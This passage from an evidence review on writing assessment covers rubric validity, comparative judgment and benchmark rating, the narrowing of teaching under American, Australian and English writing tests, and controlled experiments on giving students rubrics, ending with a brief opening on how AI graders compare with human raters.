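The results are more informative about validity. Education students graded the polished essay about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the better answer, with or without the rubric. Business students graded the better answer almost half a standard deviation higher without the rubric, but graded the two about the same with it. The rubric did not make either group favour the better answer more, even though it gave only 10% of the points to mechanics. None of the graders had been trained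 to use this rubric, and trained raters might have done better.

The scores for single criteria seem to be even stronger evidence against the rubric, but they are less trustworthy. Graders gave the polished essay an average of 8.7 out of 15 for citing sources, although it cited none. The highest score on this criterion was 22 out of 15, so the grading or the data must contain mistakes. The average is also based on 287 sets of scores, while the two groups that graded this essay had only 156 members. The total scores in the other 131 sets must have averaged about 75, well above the averages for the two groups.

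A cleaner experiment would use four essays, with a good answer and a poor one each written with and without errors. This would separate the effect of the errors from every other difference between the answers.

### Choosing the better of two texts

Comparative judgment is meant to improve agreement without reducing writing to features that are easy to score. Raters see two texts at a time and choose the better one. Each text appears in many pairs, usually with several raters, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. In the usual model, if texts A and B have qualities *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

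1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

Raters should choose A about 73% of the time if it is one unit better, and about 88% of the time if it is two units better. Because raters give no scores, a severe rater and a lenient one can make the same choices. *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* describes the results as reflecting the assessors' consensus.

This takes many judgments. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues that covered 49 assessments. With randomly chosen pairs, reaching a reliability of .70 took an average of 12 comparisons per text, and reaching .80 took 17. Reaching .90 takes 26 to 37. Much of the method's reliability therefore comes from averaging, as with the 25 quick readings per student in Godshalk's study.

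Some developers tried to save time with adaptive pairing, in which a program uses earlier results to match texts of similar estimated quality. These comparisons should be more informative, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. Supporters have reported reliabilities above .93 for this method.

Early estimates depend partly on luck. Suppose an average letter wins its first few comparisons by chance. The program then pairs it with other apparent winners, some of which were also lucky. The letter may win about half of these comparisons, so the model places it near the top. The program seldom pairs it with the average letters that could have exposed the mistake. The same happens in reverse to unlucky letters, so the scale spreads out too much. The usual reliability figure is the share of this spread that remains after subtracting the model's estimate of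 error, so it comes out too high.

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) note that simulations had already shown adaptive pairing to inflate reliability substantially, and they test for this inflation in real judgments. The examiners judged 150 essays from an English school examination, as *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes. One set of examiners judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs. Random pairing produced a lower reliability (.72), but its scale correlated slightly more with outside measures, so the higher reliability from adaptive pairing brought no visible gain in validity.

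*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is sympathetic to the method, also acknowledges a problem with the adaptive part. That problem doesn't affect random pairing. Researchers can also check reliability by splitting the raters into two groups, building a scale from each group's choices and correlating the two scales. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, list this split-halves method as one of two reliability estimates in widespread use. The check is fair only if each group's pairings and choices are independent of the other group's.

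### Comparing texts with fixed examples

Benchmark rating also uses comparison, but raters compare every text with the same few examples. Bouwer and colleagues tested the two methods on 183 texts in which Belgian primary-school pupils explained to an alien what a school is. Two undergraduates rated every text against five examples. Two other groups of six raters compared randomly paired texts, one group with half an hour of training and the other without. Each text appeared in about 15 comparisons per group.

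| Method | Raters | Approximate total time | Reliability of the final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rating | 2 | 8 hours | .91 |
| Comparative judgment, trained | 6 | 24 hours | .82 |
| Comparative judgment, untrained | 6 | 24 hours | .79 |

Benchmark rating was more reliable and took a third of the time, not counting the work of choosing the examples. But there were only two benchmark raters, so the reliability of .91 may partly reflect an unusually well-matched pair. Benchmark scores correlated at .87 with scores from the trained comparison group and .81 with scores from the untrained group. After correction for random error, these correlations rise to about 1.0 and .96, so the methods ranked the texts in nearly the same way.

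They differed more in how far apart they placed the texts. The benchmark scale put the second-weakest example at 85 and the middle one at 100, while the paired comparisons put them at 94 and 98. A rater who correctly matched a pupil's text to the second-weakest example would therefore have scored it much further below average than the comparisons suggest. This wouldn't affect a ranking but could decide whether a pupil passes.

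The earlier Dutch experiment by Bouwer and colleagues allows a test of whether benchmark rating or a checklist gains reliability at the cost of validity. Suppose the construct is the overall quality of a letter, as unlimited holistic raters would judge it. The formula at the start of this section then gives these results for one rater:

| Letters about | Method | Reliability | Corrected correlation with holistic scores | Expected correlation with overall quality |
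|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy bars | Overall score | .48 | 1 | .69 |
| Candy bars | Checklist | .64 | .97 | .78 |
| Candy bars | Benchmarks | .64 | 1.00 | .80 |
| Smurf toys | Overall score | .60 | 1 | .77 |
| Smurf toys | Checklist | .54 | .86 | .63 |
| Smurf toys | Benchmarks | .48 | .96 | .67 |

Both alternatives estimated overall quality better than a single overall score did for the candy-bar letters, but worse for the Smurf letters. On the Smurf task, the checklist also measured something noticeably different from overall quality, while benchmark scores stayed close to overall quality on both tasks. These are rough estimates from 34 letters per task, and the differences in reliability were not statistically significant.

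Benchmark rating has a clearer advantage when a school applies a fixed standard. Differences between pupils made up 33% of the variance in benchmark scores, a larger share than with either other method. Bouwer and colleagues estimate that, with four writing tasks, two benchmark raters per task would be enough for a coefficient of .70, one fewer than the other methods need.

Comparing whole texts avoids the narrowing that a checklist can cause, but raters could still agree for poor reasons. If they all preferred longer texts, benchmark rating and comparative judgment would both be reliable and correlate highly with each other. In the Belgian study, raters saw the pupils' texts with spelling and punctuation already corrected, which removed one possible influence but not length. Researchers could test for the influence of length by adding some pairs in which one text is a padded copy of the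 other and seeing which one raters choose.

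## Does teaching to a rubric narrow what students write?

Teaching to a rubric can narrow what students write, but there is better evidence on what teachers teach than on what students produce. Construct narrowing means that teaching, learning or writing shrinks to the part of the construct that the rubric scores. Most of the evidence comes from state and national tests, where the rubric's effect is hard to separate from those of the task and the pressure to raise scores.

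### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of rubrics often treat three separate claims as one. One is that teachers stop teaching whatever the rubric leaves out. Researchers could test this by observing lessons before and after a school adopts a rubric, and in similar schools that don't use it. Interviews with teachers are easier to arrange, but a teacher who dislikes a test may exaggerate its effects.

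Another claim is that students write to a formula. A child who has learned one might write the library letter like this:

> The library should open on Saturday for three reasons. First, it is good for studying. Next, it is good for reading. Last, books are free. In conclusion, these are the three reasons why the library should open on Saturday.

This version is tidier than the original and could easily score higher for organisation and mechanics. But it leaves out the nine people at the door and the remark about the heating, which were the best reasons for a council to agree. To find out whether the child now uses the formula for all writing, researchers would also need to see what the child writes when nobody will score it with the rubric. A child who uses the formula only in tests has lost some lesson time but can still write in other ways.

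The remaining claim is score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than ability does. Checking for it requires a second test of the same ability, one that teachers have not prepared students for. If scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations on the familiar test and by 0.1 on the second, most of the gain has not carried over. Because writing varies so much between tasks and genres, the second test should include several kinds of writing.

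The education researcher Daniel Koretz has done much of the work on score inflation. In a 1991 study, he and his colleagues followed a school district that had replaced its mathematics test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year when the district switched tests, then recovered within four years. But when the researchers brought back the old test, pupils did much worse on it than earlier pupils had.

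Koretz and Sheila Barron found a similar gap in Kentucky in 1998. Fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while Kentucky's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress had hardly changed. The state test relied heavily on written answers, so score inflation can also affect tests that aren't multiple-choice. But neither study measured essay writing, and a similar comparison for an essay rubric would be much better evidence.

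### The five-paragraph essay in American state tests

Mabry's *Writing to the Rubric* (1999) argued that standardised scoring makes raters more consistent and schools easier to compare, but also standardises the teaching of writing. ASCD's *The negative impact of testing writing skills* cites Mabry and the English professor George Hillocks as part of a "solid core of evidence" that high-stakes testing harms teaching and achievement. Hillocks's work is good evidence about teaching, but it can't establish the effect on achievement.

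*The Testing Trap* (Hillocks, 2002) examines writing tests in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. It draws on interviews with more than 350 people, mostly teachers and administrators in six districts per state, and on teaching materials, state documents, scoring guides and the sample essays that illustrate each score. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) reports that nearly 55% of those interviewed in Texas and 72% in Illinois concentrated on formulaic writing, mainly the five-paragraph essay. In Kentucky and New York, only 6% and 5% of teachers mentioned teaching any such formula.

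Education Week (2001) describes the formula as an introduction, three paragraphs that each make a point, and a conclusion. One district, in Illinois or Texas, had considered introducing it in kindergarten by teaching children to say they had three reasons for something. A third-grade teacher there taught it using "first, next, last", and told the researchers, "we pound it, pound it, pound it!" None of the teachers they interviewed in that district mentioned teaching students to develop the substance of an argument.

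The sample essays suggest why teachers thought this would be enough. One Texas task asked whether all teenagers should do a year of unpaid community service after leaving school. The scoring guide emphasised "elaboration", but its example of a fully elaborated reason consisted mostly of unsupported claims. The closest thing to evidence was the writer's $350 monthly bill for a Nissan sports car and its insurance. The guide also praised the "convincing evidence" in a top-scoring essay. The student wrote that the three-month summer break was too short for students to forget what they had learned, then wrote from personal experience that it was easy to forget material over the summer.

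Hillocks therefore shows that the tests could reward poor arguments, and that many teachers taught a form that suited the tests. The percentages are less precise than the number of interviews suggests, because some districts had made the formula their policy and several teachers in one district may have been reporting a single decision. The interviews also can't show how many teachers already taught the five-paragraph essay before the tests arrived. The sample essays show what the states rewarded, but they aren't a random sample of what students wrote.

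### Australia's ten criteria

Australia's national literacy and numeracy tests (NAPLAN) include a 40-minute writing task for pupils in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. Raters score each text on ten criteria, each with a maximum of between 3 and 6 points. In 2018 the American writing specialist Les Perelman criticised this rubric in *Towards a new NAPLAN*, a report for a teachers' union in New South Wales.

Perelman mainly objected that the rubric put technical skills ahead of meaning. Spelling was worth up to 6 points and ideas only 5. To get full marks for spelling, a pupil had to spell everything correctly and use enough words from an official list, such as at least 15 that the list classed as "difficult". The rubric had a criterion for audience, although the task did not specify an audience. Perelman also thought the rubric virtually required a five-paragraph essay, a form he considered useful for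 beginners but too restrictive for older pupils.

The NSW Teachers Federation's *NAPLAN fosters bad writing* (2018) includes Perelman's satirical guide to a top score. He advises pupils to memorise difficult words and use them throughout the essay without worrying much about their meaning, to address the reader as "you", and to put one or two adjectives next to every noun. The guide is useful for finding weaknesses in the rubric, but it is not evidence that many pupils write like this. To test whether the advice works, raters could score essays written to the guide alongside ordinary essays.

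The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which runs the tests, replied that Perelman was comparing NAPLAN with tests that had different purposes. According to Education Career's *NAPLAN writing criticised*, ACARA also said that the marking guide focused on the fundamentals of effective writing, namely spelling and grammar. The point about purposes is fair, since a test of basic skills need not cover everything that good writers do. But it doesn't justify a school treating the result as a measure of writing in general, and ACARA largely conceded Perelman's description of the rubric when it said the guide focused on spelling and grammar.

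The balance between technical skills and meaning depends on which criteria count as technical. *WAR* (2020), a review for ACARA by the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), classes only audience, ideas, and character and setting as compositional in the narrative rubric. These carry 15 of the 47 points. *Review of the NAPLAN marking rubrics for Narrative and Persuasive Writing* (Humphry, 2020) uses a broader category, "authorial choices", which also includes text structure and vocabulary. This category carries 24 of the 48 points in the persuasive rubric.

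The weights can make the same change in a pupil's writing look like progress or decline. Suppose a pupil spends a term on spelling and punctuation instead of storytelling, and gains 4 of the 32 technical points but loses 2 of the 15 compositional ones. The total rises by 2. If composition carried 32 points and technical skills 15, the same proportional changes would lower the total by about 2.4.

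Humphry found that NAPLAN scores correlated very highly with rankings from paired comparisons of the texts. This is good evidence that the rubric can put existing texts in a sensible order. It is much weaker evidence of how the rubric affects teaching, because good spellers may also tend to have good ideas before anyone drills them in spelling. If teachers then concentrate on spelling, it may become less closely correlated with good ideas, and the rubric would become a worse measure of writing.

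Some of Perelman's concerns also appear in both 2020 reviews. ACER criticised rules that make raters count, such as one that requires at least three persuasive devices for a score of 2. Under that rule, a pupil who uses two devices brilliantly might score lower than one who uses three badly. ACER also warned that using similar tasks every year could stultify teaching. Humphry recommended fewer criteria, no counting rules, and holistic criteria for the strongest writers.

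Some evidence suggests that the test also helped. ACER cites a 2019 study by Wyatt-Smith and Jackson in which educators said NAPLAN had drawn attention to writing and created opportunities for teacher training. By contrast, a 2022 Monash Lens opinion article by academics, *What AERO's report of writing development in Australia doesn't want to talk about*, says NAPLAN pushes English teachers towards a uniform approach and takes time from other kinds of writing. A test can lead schools to spend more time on writing while narrowing the kind of writing they teach. Neither source compares lessons before and after NAPLAN was introduced.

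National scores show no obvious sign of inflation. Education Career's *Stagnant NAPLAN prompts action* reports that Year 9 writing results had fallen since 2011. The Australian Education Research Organisation's *Writing development* (2022) found that only 4% of Year 9 pupils got full marks for audience in the persuasive tests from 2011 to 2018, so any coaching for top marks on this criterion rarely worked. But falling scores rule out neither narrower teaching nor inflation, because ability could have fallen even faster.

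The basic design has changed little since the reviews. The marking guide that Victoria's assessment authority posted in October 2025 still had ten criteria (VCAA, 2025). According to ACARA's *NAPLAN* page, pupils still write either a narrative or a persuasive text and don't find out which until the test period. This uncertainty discourages schools from preparing pupils for only one of the two, but the test gives schools no direct reason to teach informative writing, which is also in the curriculum.

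### England's changing rules

England has repeatedly changed how strictly its writing criteria apply, partly because policymakers worried about narrow teaching. *A review of approaches to assessing writing at the end of primary education*, written by Cuff for the exams regulator, Ofqual, traces these changes. In the first national assessments, which were for younger and older pupils, teachers judged each pupil's work against over 100 specific statements across English, mathematics and science. The process was slow. It also fragmented teaching and encouraged teachers to tick items off a list.

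When assessments for 11-year-olds began in 1995, teachers instead used "best fit", choosing the level description that most closely matched the pupil's work, so strengths could make up for weaknesses. Critics later argued that this flexibility narrowed teaching, because pupils did not have to meet every criterion and schools could neglect some. In 2016 the government therefore introduced "secure fit", under which a pupil had to meet every statement for a standard and for the standards below it.

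Critics soon repeated the old complaint about ticking boxes, and they also thought the new rule was unfair to pupils with one particular weakness, such as poor spelling. From 2018, teachers could award a standard despite a particular weakness if they had good reason to think that counting it would prevent an accurate judgement. The revised framework also put more emphasis on composition and made the technical requirements less prescriptive.

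Both complaints could be right, because the two rules create different incentives. Best fit is compensatory, so it can encourage teachers to skip a criterion such as punctuation when a pupil's other work is strong enough. Secure fit is conjunctive, so a single minor criterion can decide the result. If a pupil has met every statement except one about punctuation, writing a better story won't raise the result, and the teacher has a reason to spend a week on punctuation instead.

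This explanation is plausible, but Cuff's history records what critics and policymakers said and doesn't measure how lessons changed. Other changes also make it hard to isolate the effect of the rule. In 2013, for example, England replaced its external writing test with teacher assessment of writing and a separate test of grammar, punctuation and spelling, and technical skills counted in both.

The argument continued in October 2026, when *Scrap SPaG test and replace scaled SATs scores, report says* (Kenney, 2026) described proposals from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, to scrap the grammar, punctuation and spelling test and stop publishing results for individual schools. If the government did both at once and teaching became broader, nobody would know whether the content of the test or the publication of results had been narrowing it. Making the changes at different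 times in different areas would help to show which was responsible.

### Is the rubric itself to blame?

Some critics think rubrics would narrow writing even without official tests. In *The Trouble with Rubrics* (2006), the education writer Alfie Kohn argued that rubrics standardise how teachers judge writing and how students think about it. He also thought that students who constantly check how well they are doing become less interested in what they are writing. On this view, a better list of criteria would not solve the problem.

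Vicki Spandel, who helped popularise scoring writing by traits, replied the same year in *In Defense of Rubrics*. She argued that rubrics vary greatly in quality, and that good ones come from careful reading of students' work and help students revise. Without a rubric, teachers still have standards, but students may have to guess what they are. Heidi Andrade made a related point in *The Trouble with a Narrow View of Rubrics* (2006), distinguishing rubrics used to assign grades from those students use to assess and improve their own drafts.

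A rubric can also direct attention to something teachers would otherwise neglect. Andrade's rubric for persuasive essays covered reasons against the writer's claim as well as reasons for it. Hillocks advised a high-school programme near Chicago that taught ninth-graders to use evidence, explain why it supported their claims and answer objections. The scoring guide covered the same skills, and the tests included statistics and testimony for students to use. By the end of the year, scores had risen by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

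This is encouraging evidence that teaching to a rubric can broaden writing if the rubric scores something worth teaching. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the rubric itself, because students also got five or six weeks of teaching about argument and Hillocks reports no comparison group. The final test closely matched the teaching, so some of the gain might not have appeared in an ordinary essay. Researchers should test for this kind of score inflation in all rubrics, including those that reformers like.

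Even good criteria can displace learning if students and teachers treat meeting them as the whole aim. *Assessment as learning?* (Torrance, 2007) examined post-secondary education and training, where tutors used explicit objectives, criteria and feedback to help students succeed. Torrance warned that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning, partly because so much coaching removed the challenge. A student could then meet each criterion without being able to do similar work alone.

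Torrance's findings suggest that narrowing doesn't require a national writing test or published school results. They don't show what rubrics do when nothing is at stake, because the students still needed to meet the criteria to get their qualifications. Kohn and Andrade disagree most clearly about ungraded work. Experiments that give students rubrics, described in the next section, could help settle the dispute if they also scored qualities the rubrics left out.

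### Separating the rubric from the stakes

Rubrics usually arrive with official tests, so it is easy to blame one for the effects of the other. Newkirk (2000), for example, attacked "prompt-and-rubric teaching" but said that state testing was driving it. The best available comparison comes from four of the states Hillocks studied:

| State | Writing task | Formal stakes | Scoring | Reported teaching a formula |
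|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A question with no background information, most of a school day | High | Holistic | 55% |
| Illinois | A question with no background information, 40 minutes | Low | Separate features | 72% |
| Kentucky | A portfolio on the student's own topics, a year or more | High | Holistic | 6% |
| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts in the test | High | Holistic | 5% |

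Formulaic teaching was most common in Illinois, where the stakes were low, and rare in Kentucky and New York, where they were high, so high stakes alone can't explain the pattern. Stakes may still matter, because Hillocks says teachers in Illinois were also under pressure to raise scores.

The writing task fits the pattern better. In Texas and Illinois, students had to argue about an unfamiliar question without any facts, and essays could get top scores without evidence. A formula helped them organise what little they could say. Students in New York had texts to draw on, and those in Kentucky had time to find their own material. But the states also differed in curricula and teacher training, and four states are too few to separate these influences.

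The table also doesn't show that analytic rubrics cause more narrowing than holistic ones. Illinois scored separate features and had the highest rate of formulaic teaching, but more than half of those interviewed in Texas, where students got a single score, also concentrated on a formula. Teachers can find a formula in the sample essays even if the rubric never lists its parts. Analytic rubrics might still make some kinds of narrowing more likely, because teachers can see from a list of criteria exactly what earns points. Testing this would require giving similar schools the two kinds of rubric with the same task, sample essays and stakes, which none of these studies did.

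## Does showing learners the rubric help them?

Learners who see the rubric usually score higher on the work it covers, but the benefit varies widely. Most experiments combined the rubric with other help, such as model texts or guided revision, and researchers typically scored the work with the same rubric the learners had seen. There is much less evidence that learners write better later, without the rubric.

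### How a rubric might help

If a child knows that a letter asking the council to open the library will be scored on how it handles opposing views, they can plan to address the cost and then check their draft against the rubric. A comment that the organisation is weak is also easier to understand for a child who has read what good organisation involves. Researchers call this planning, checking and adjusting "self-regulated learning". Some also expect rubrics to raise self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular task, because a clear goal makes progress easier to see.

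Andrade and Du (2005), in *Student Perspectives on Rubric-Referenced Assessment*, held focus groups with 14 undergraduates, who said they used rubrics to plan, check their work and make sense of feedback. The students felt less anxious about assignments. But most did not read the whole rubric, and some seemed to treat it as a guide to what one teacher wanted rather than to good work in the subject.

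Sadler, who objected to grading by preset criteria, argued in 2014 that words can't communicate a standard to students. A child who can't yet tell a detailed reason from a vague one may learn little from reading "detailed reasons" in a rubric. Sadler thinks students have to learn what quality is by evaluating a lot of real work.

### The average effect

Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, build on a meta-analysis that the same four researchers published in 2023. It covered studies with control groups, from primary school to university. These are its average effects, in standard deviations:

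| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance after the intervention | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Improvement in performance | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Self-regulated learning | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
| Self-efficacy | 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.29 |

Small studies of performance tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Allowing for moderate publication bias lowers the estimated effect on performance to 0.45, and allowing for severe bias lowers it to 0.33. With an effect of 0.45, the average student with a rubric would score higher than about 67% of students without one, and a randomly chosen student with a rubric would outscore a randomly chosen student without one about 62% of the time.

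The effect varies widely around the average. The researchers estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.56 to 1.70, which implies that about one comparison in six would favour the students without a rubric. They tested eleven study characteristics that might explain the variation, including students' age, the length of the intervention and the number of criteria and levels in the rubric, but none was significantly related to performance after the intervention. When the researchers analysed improvement instead, the effect was 0.99 in secondary schools and only 0.03 in primary schools. But it also seemed to shrink as students got older, and that result came from only two studies.

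The evidence on how rubrics affect students' confidence is limited and inconsistent. According to Jonsson and colleagues, a 2017 meta-analysis of self-assessment found that students who used rubrics had lower self-efficacy than students who didn't. A rubric can make a task seem more manageable, but it can also show students how much a top score demands.

### Learning from a model text and a rubric

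Andrade, Du and Wang (2008), in *Putting Rubrics to the Test*, studied 116 pupils in grades 3 and 4 who each wrote a story or an essay. Pupils in the treatment group read a model text, listed the qualities that made it effective, and then used a rubric to assess their first drafts. The comparison group also listed the qualities of good writing and reviewed their drafts, but without a model or a rubric.

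Andrade and Warner's *Beyond “I Give Myself an A”* describes how pupils assessed their own drafts. They underlined a phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", with a coloured pencil, then used the same colour to underline the place in their draft where they had done it. If they couldn't find one, they wrote themselves a reminder at the top of the page before going on to the next phrase. The pupil who wrote the library letter would find an opinion in the first sentence, but would have only "Thats why you should open it" to underline for a "satisfying conclusion".

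The treatment group scored higher in total and on the rubric's individual criteria. Jonsson and colleagues give effects of 0.66 to 0.99 for this study. According to Andrade and Warner, the treatment group averaged a low B in ordinary classroom grades and the comparison group a high C. The analysis accounted for the pupils' earlier achievement, gender, previous use of rubrics and time spent writing.

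Extra writing time probably doesn't explain the gain. Andrade et al. (2009), in *Rubric-Referenced Self-Assessment and Self-Efficacy for Writing*, used the same treatment with 268 pupils in grades 3 to 7. The treatment classes averaged 159 minutes of writing and the comparison classes 156. But those figures leave out the lessons on the model and the rubric, so the treatment may still have given pupils more teaching about what makes writing good.

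The 2009 study also shows how hard it is to run a clean experiment in schools. The researchers assigned nine whole classes to each group, balancing grade level and the teachers' previous use of rubrics instead of assigning classes at random. A few unusually good teachers in one group could therefore produce a difference that looks like an effect of the treatment. Self-efficacy, the main outcome, rose in both groups as the pupils wrote. Girls in the treatment group gained more than girls in the comparison group, but there was no such difference among boys.

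The 2008 result is good evidence that the whole package helped pupils produce higher-scoring work. It can't show whether they needed the rubric, since the model text or the careful checking might have been enough.

### Is it the rubric, the model or the checking?

*College Students' Use of a Writing Rubric* tried to separate the effect of a rubric from that of self-assessment. In its experiment, 56 students assessed drafts of a five-page paper with a long rubric, a short rubric or an open-ended tool. The three groups did not differ in the quality of their final papers or in self-efficacy, though students with the long rubric reported using self-assessment more productively than those with the open-ended tool. With fewer than 20 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. It may also be that students benefit from being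 made to reread a draft critically, whatever tool they use.

*Unraveling the effects of rubrics and exemplars on student writing performance* (Lipnevich, Panadero and Calistro, 2022) gave model texts a better test by comparing them (as "exemplars") with rubrics. High-school students wrote a first draft, then revised it using these tools after their teachers had shown them how. The effect sizes, 0.92 to 1.62, were among the largest in the research on rubrics.

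Ferlazzo (2023), a blogger who writes for teachers, reports that rubrics did slightly better than exemplars, both did better than telling students to try their best, and giving students both tools added little. Lipnevich and colleagues report that results varied somewhat across their three measures of performance, so the order was not the same for every outcome. Even so, if a rubric alone can work about as well as sample texts, Sadler's claim that written standards can't communicate quality is too strong. But the students were revising essays they had just written, so the experiment is weaker evidence that either tool taught them to recognise quality in general.

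Ferlazzo objects that students saw the tools only after writing a first draft. The results may therefore be less useful to teachers who want to help students plan, but they are easier for researchers to interpret. Any difference between the groups had to come from the revision, because nobody could have used the rubric to improve the first draft.

Research on exemplars has many of the same problems as research on rubrics. *A systematic review of the educational uses and effects of exemplars* (To, Panadero and Carless, 2022) covered 40 studies and found that teachers often combined exemplars with rubrics, peer assessment or self-assessment. Many of the studies also evaluated students only after the intervention, which makes it hard to tell how much they improved.

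### Handing out the rubric or practising with it

Handing out a rubric doesn't seem to be enough to help most schoolchildren. In a 2001 study, Andrade gave eighth-graders a rubric for each of three essays and explained it. They scored higher than other students on only one of the three, although they could later name more of the criteria. One possible reason is that the first rubric's wording was hard for students to follow. In a 2013 study, researchers only posted a rubric in an online discussion forum for university students, and the effects ranged from −0.18 to 0.12.

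Teaching students to assess their own drafts against a rubric doesn't always improve their writing. In *Role of rubric-referenced self-assessment in learning to write* (Andrade and Boulay, 2003), girls who had these lessons scored higher on a historical fiction essay, but boys did not. Neither group scored higher on an essay about literature. The researchers suggest that the lessons may have been too limited.

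Jonsson and colleagues looked for patterns in 15 of the better studies from the 2023 meta-analysis. They conclude that in the successful interventions, someone explained the rubric and how to use it, and students produced work, got feedback on it or assessed it themselves, and then revised it.

This advice is sensible, but Jonsson and colleagues' summary of the studies supports it only weakly. All seven successful interventions taught students how to use the rubric to improve their work, but so did four of the six less successful ones. If this teaching made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Three interventions explained the rubric, taught students to use it, gave feedback and allowed revision, yet had effects between −0.25 and −0.05. Jonsson and colleagues recommend treating their findings mainly as hypotheses.

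They also suggest why those three interventions failed. In two of them, the rubrics for science answers listed criteria such as detail and the use of scientific words. One question was whether sugar dissolves faster as loose crystals or as cubes, and a child who doesn't know can't learn the answer from a rubric that lists detail as a criterion. The developers of the third rubric admitted that it was hard for primary-school pupils to understand. A rubric may therefore help most when students already have the knowledge they need and only have to work out how to use it.

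Some students may also be better at using rubrics than others. *The impact of rubrics and scripts on self-regulation, self-efficacy and performance* compared rubrics with scripts in group work by 134 students. Scripts guide students through the steps of a task. Students with very high previous achievement gained the most from rubrics, while scripts also worked well for students with intermediate achievement. This may be because a list of steps is easier to follow than a description of the finished product.

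### Do learners judge their own work more accurately?

Rubrics could improve students' work by helping them judge its current quality. To test this, researchers have to measure the accuracy of self-assessment separately from performance. Many students overrate their work, so if a rubric helps them write better essays, their self-assessments may look more accurate even if they would have given themselves the same scores without it.

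In *Do Rubrics Enhance Self-Assessment Accuracy?*, Krebs, Waldeyer and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by introducing the rubric only after students had finished writing. Three of the four researchers had already used this design in an earlier study of 93 German students in grades 11 and 12. The students all learned four criteria for a good scientific abstract: content, sentence structure and grammar, scientific style, and structure. They spent 20 minutes reading a short article on whether chewing gum improves thinking and another 20 writing an abstract of it. Then they rated their abstracts on each criterion using a six-point scale. Half had a rubric that described all six levels, and the other half had only the scale.

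Students with the rubric rated their own work closer to an expert's ratings, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups underrated their work on average, but the rubric group did so by less. Students with the rubric also found the task easier, but they were not significantly better at telling which of the four criteria they had done best and worst on.

In the 2024 experiment, 118 students rated their abstracts in the same way, then chose which criteria they wanted more teaching on and revised their work. The rubric again made their ratings more accurate, but it did not make their choices or revisions more effective. One explanation is that students need to know which quality of their work is weakest to choose what to work on, and the earlier experiment found no clear improvement in their ability to identify it. Krebs and colleagues conclude that students who assess their work accurately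 don't necessarily regulate their learning effectively.

Andrade and Warner similarly think that students benefit from critiquing their own work whether or not they judge it accurately. A student who wrongly decides that their opening is weak may still improve it. They recommend keeping self-assessments private and not counting them towards a grade, because students tend to rate themselves higher when the rating counts.

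It's less clear which students gain the most accuracy. Stronger students tend to underrate their work and weaker ones to overrate it, but some of this happens because students' and teachers' scores are imperfectly correlated. Suppose the two sets of scores have the same average and spread, and correlate at .4. Students whom the teacher places one standard deviation above the average will, on average, place themselves only 0.4 above it, so they seem to underrate themselves by 0.6. The reverse happens to students below the average. In the experiment with 93 students, the rubric's benefit did not depend significantly on how good the abstract was, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

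The expert in that experiment used the same rubric that some of the students were given. The other students had to guess what the expert meant by each of the six levels, so they were bound to be at a disadvantage. The rubric may have taught students how the expert separated the six levels rather than how to recognise good writing.

### Scoring learners with the rubric they were given

The same problem affects most of the research on performance. Suppose two groups write to the council, and only one has seen the rubric from Andrade's research. The rubric's highest level for ideas requires writers to give "3 clear, detailed reasons" and address opposing views. Children who have read it may add a third reason and a sentence about the cost. If that raises their score for ideas by one level, or one point, and total scores have a standard deviation of three points, the effect is 0.33 standard deviations.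 This is as large as the average effect in the 2023 meta-analysis after the correction for severe publication bias.

Such a gain may reflect better writing, since answering the council's main objection makes the letter more persuasive. The children in the other group may have been able to write an answer without knowing that it counted. But a child who adds a sentence because the rubric rewards it may not do so in the next letter. A rubric that rewards exactly three reasons could even encourage the formulaic writing that some state tests produced.

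*Explicit Content* (2021) reports some of the most direct evidence on this problem. In one of its two experiments, all students in a political science course received general writing instruction, and one group was also taught in detail how to use the rubric for their assignments. Across the two experiments, the specific skills taught improved slightly, while related skills that weren't explicitly taught stayed the same or got slightly worse. The differences were small, but this pattern is what construct narrowing would look like, and a study that scored only the skills taught would have missed it.

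Few of the studies that Jonsson and colleagues reviewed provide a more independent check. In one, secondary-school students analysed three landscapes in turn, with feedback after each, and those with a rubric did better on all three. The advantage therefore lasted beyond the first task, but the study doesn't show whether it would have lasted without the rubric. Another study measured engineering students' knowledge of several topics, and six of its eight effect sizes were 0.11 or less. Even in that study, the researchers used rubrics to evaluate that knowledge.

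In a better test, both groups would write something new a few weeks later, without a rubric. Raters who didn't know which group each student was in could score the texts by comparative judgment. If the students who had practised with a rubric still did better, they would have learned something about writing and not only about the rubric.

The closest existing evidence concerns self-assessment more generally. Andrade and Warner cite a 2003 study by MacDonald and Boud that linked training in self-assessment to better results in external national examinations. Teachers don't control how those examinations are marked, so the gains are less likely to reflect only familiarity with a classroom rubric. But the students might have done just as well with the same training and no rubric.

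## Do AI graders show the same faults as human raters?

AI graders show most of the same faults as human raters, and they differ from one another in severity far more than trained people do. There is no good evidence that their halo effect is worse. Averaging scores from several AI graders may help less than averaging scores from several people, because different models often make the same mistakes.

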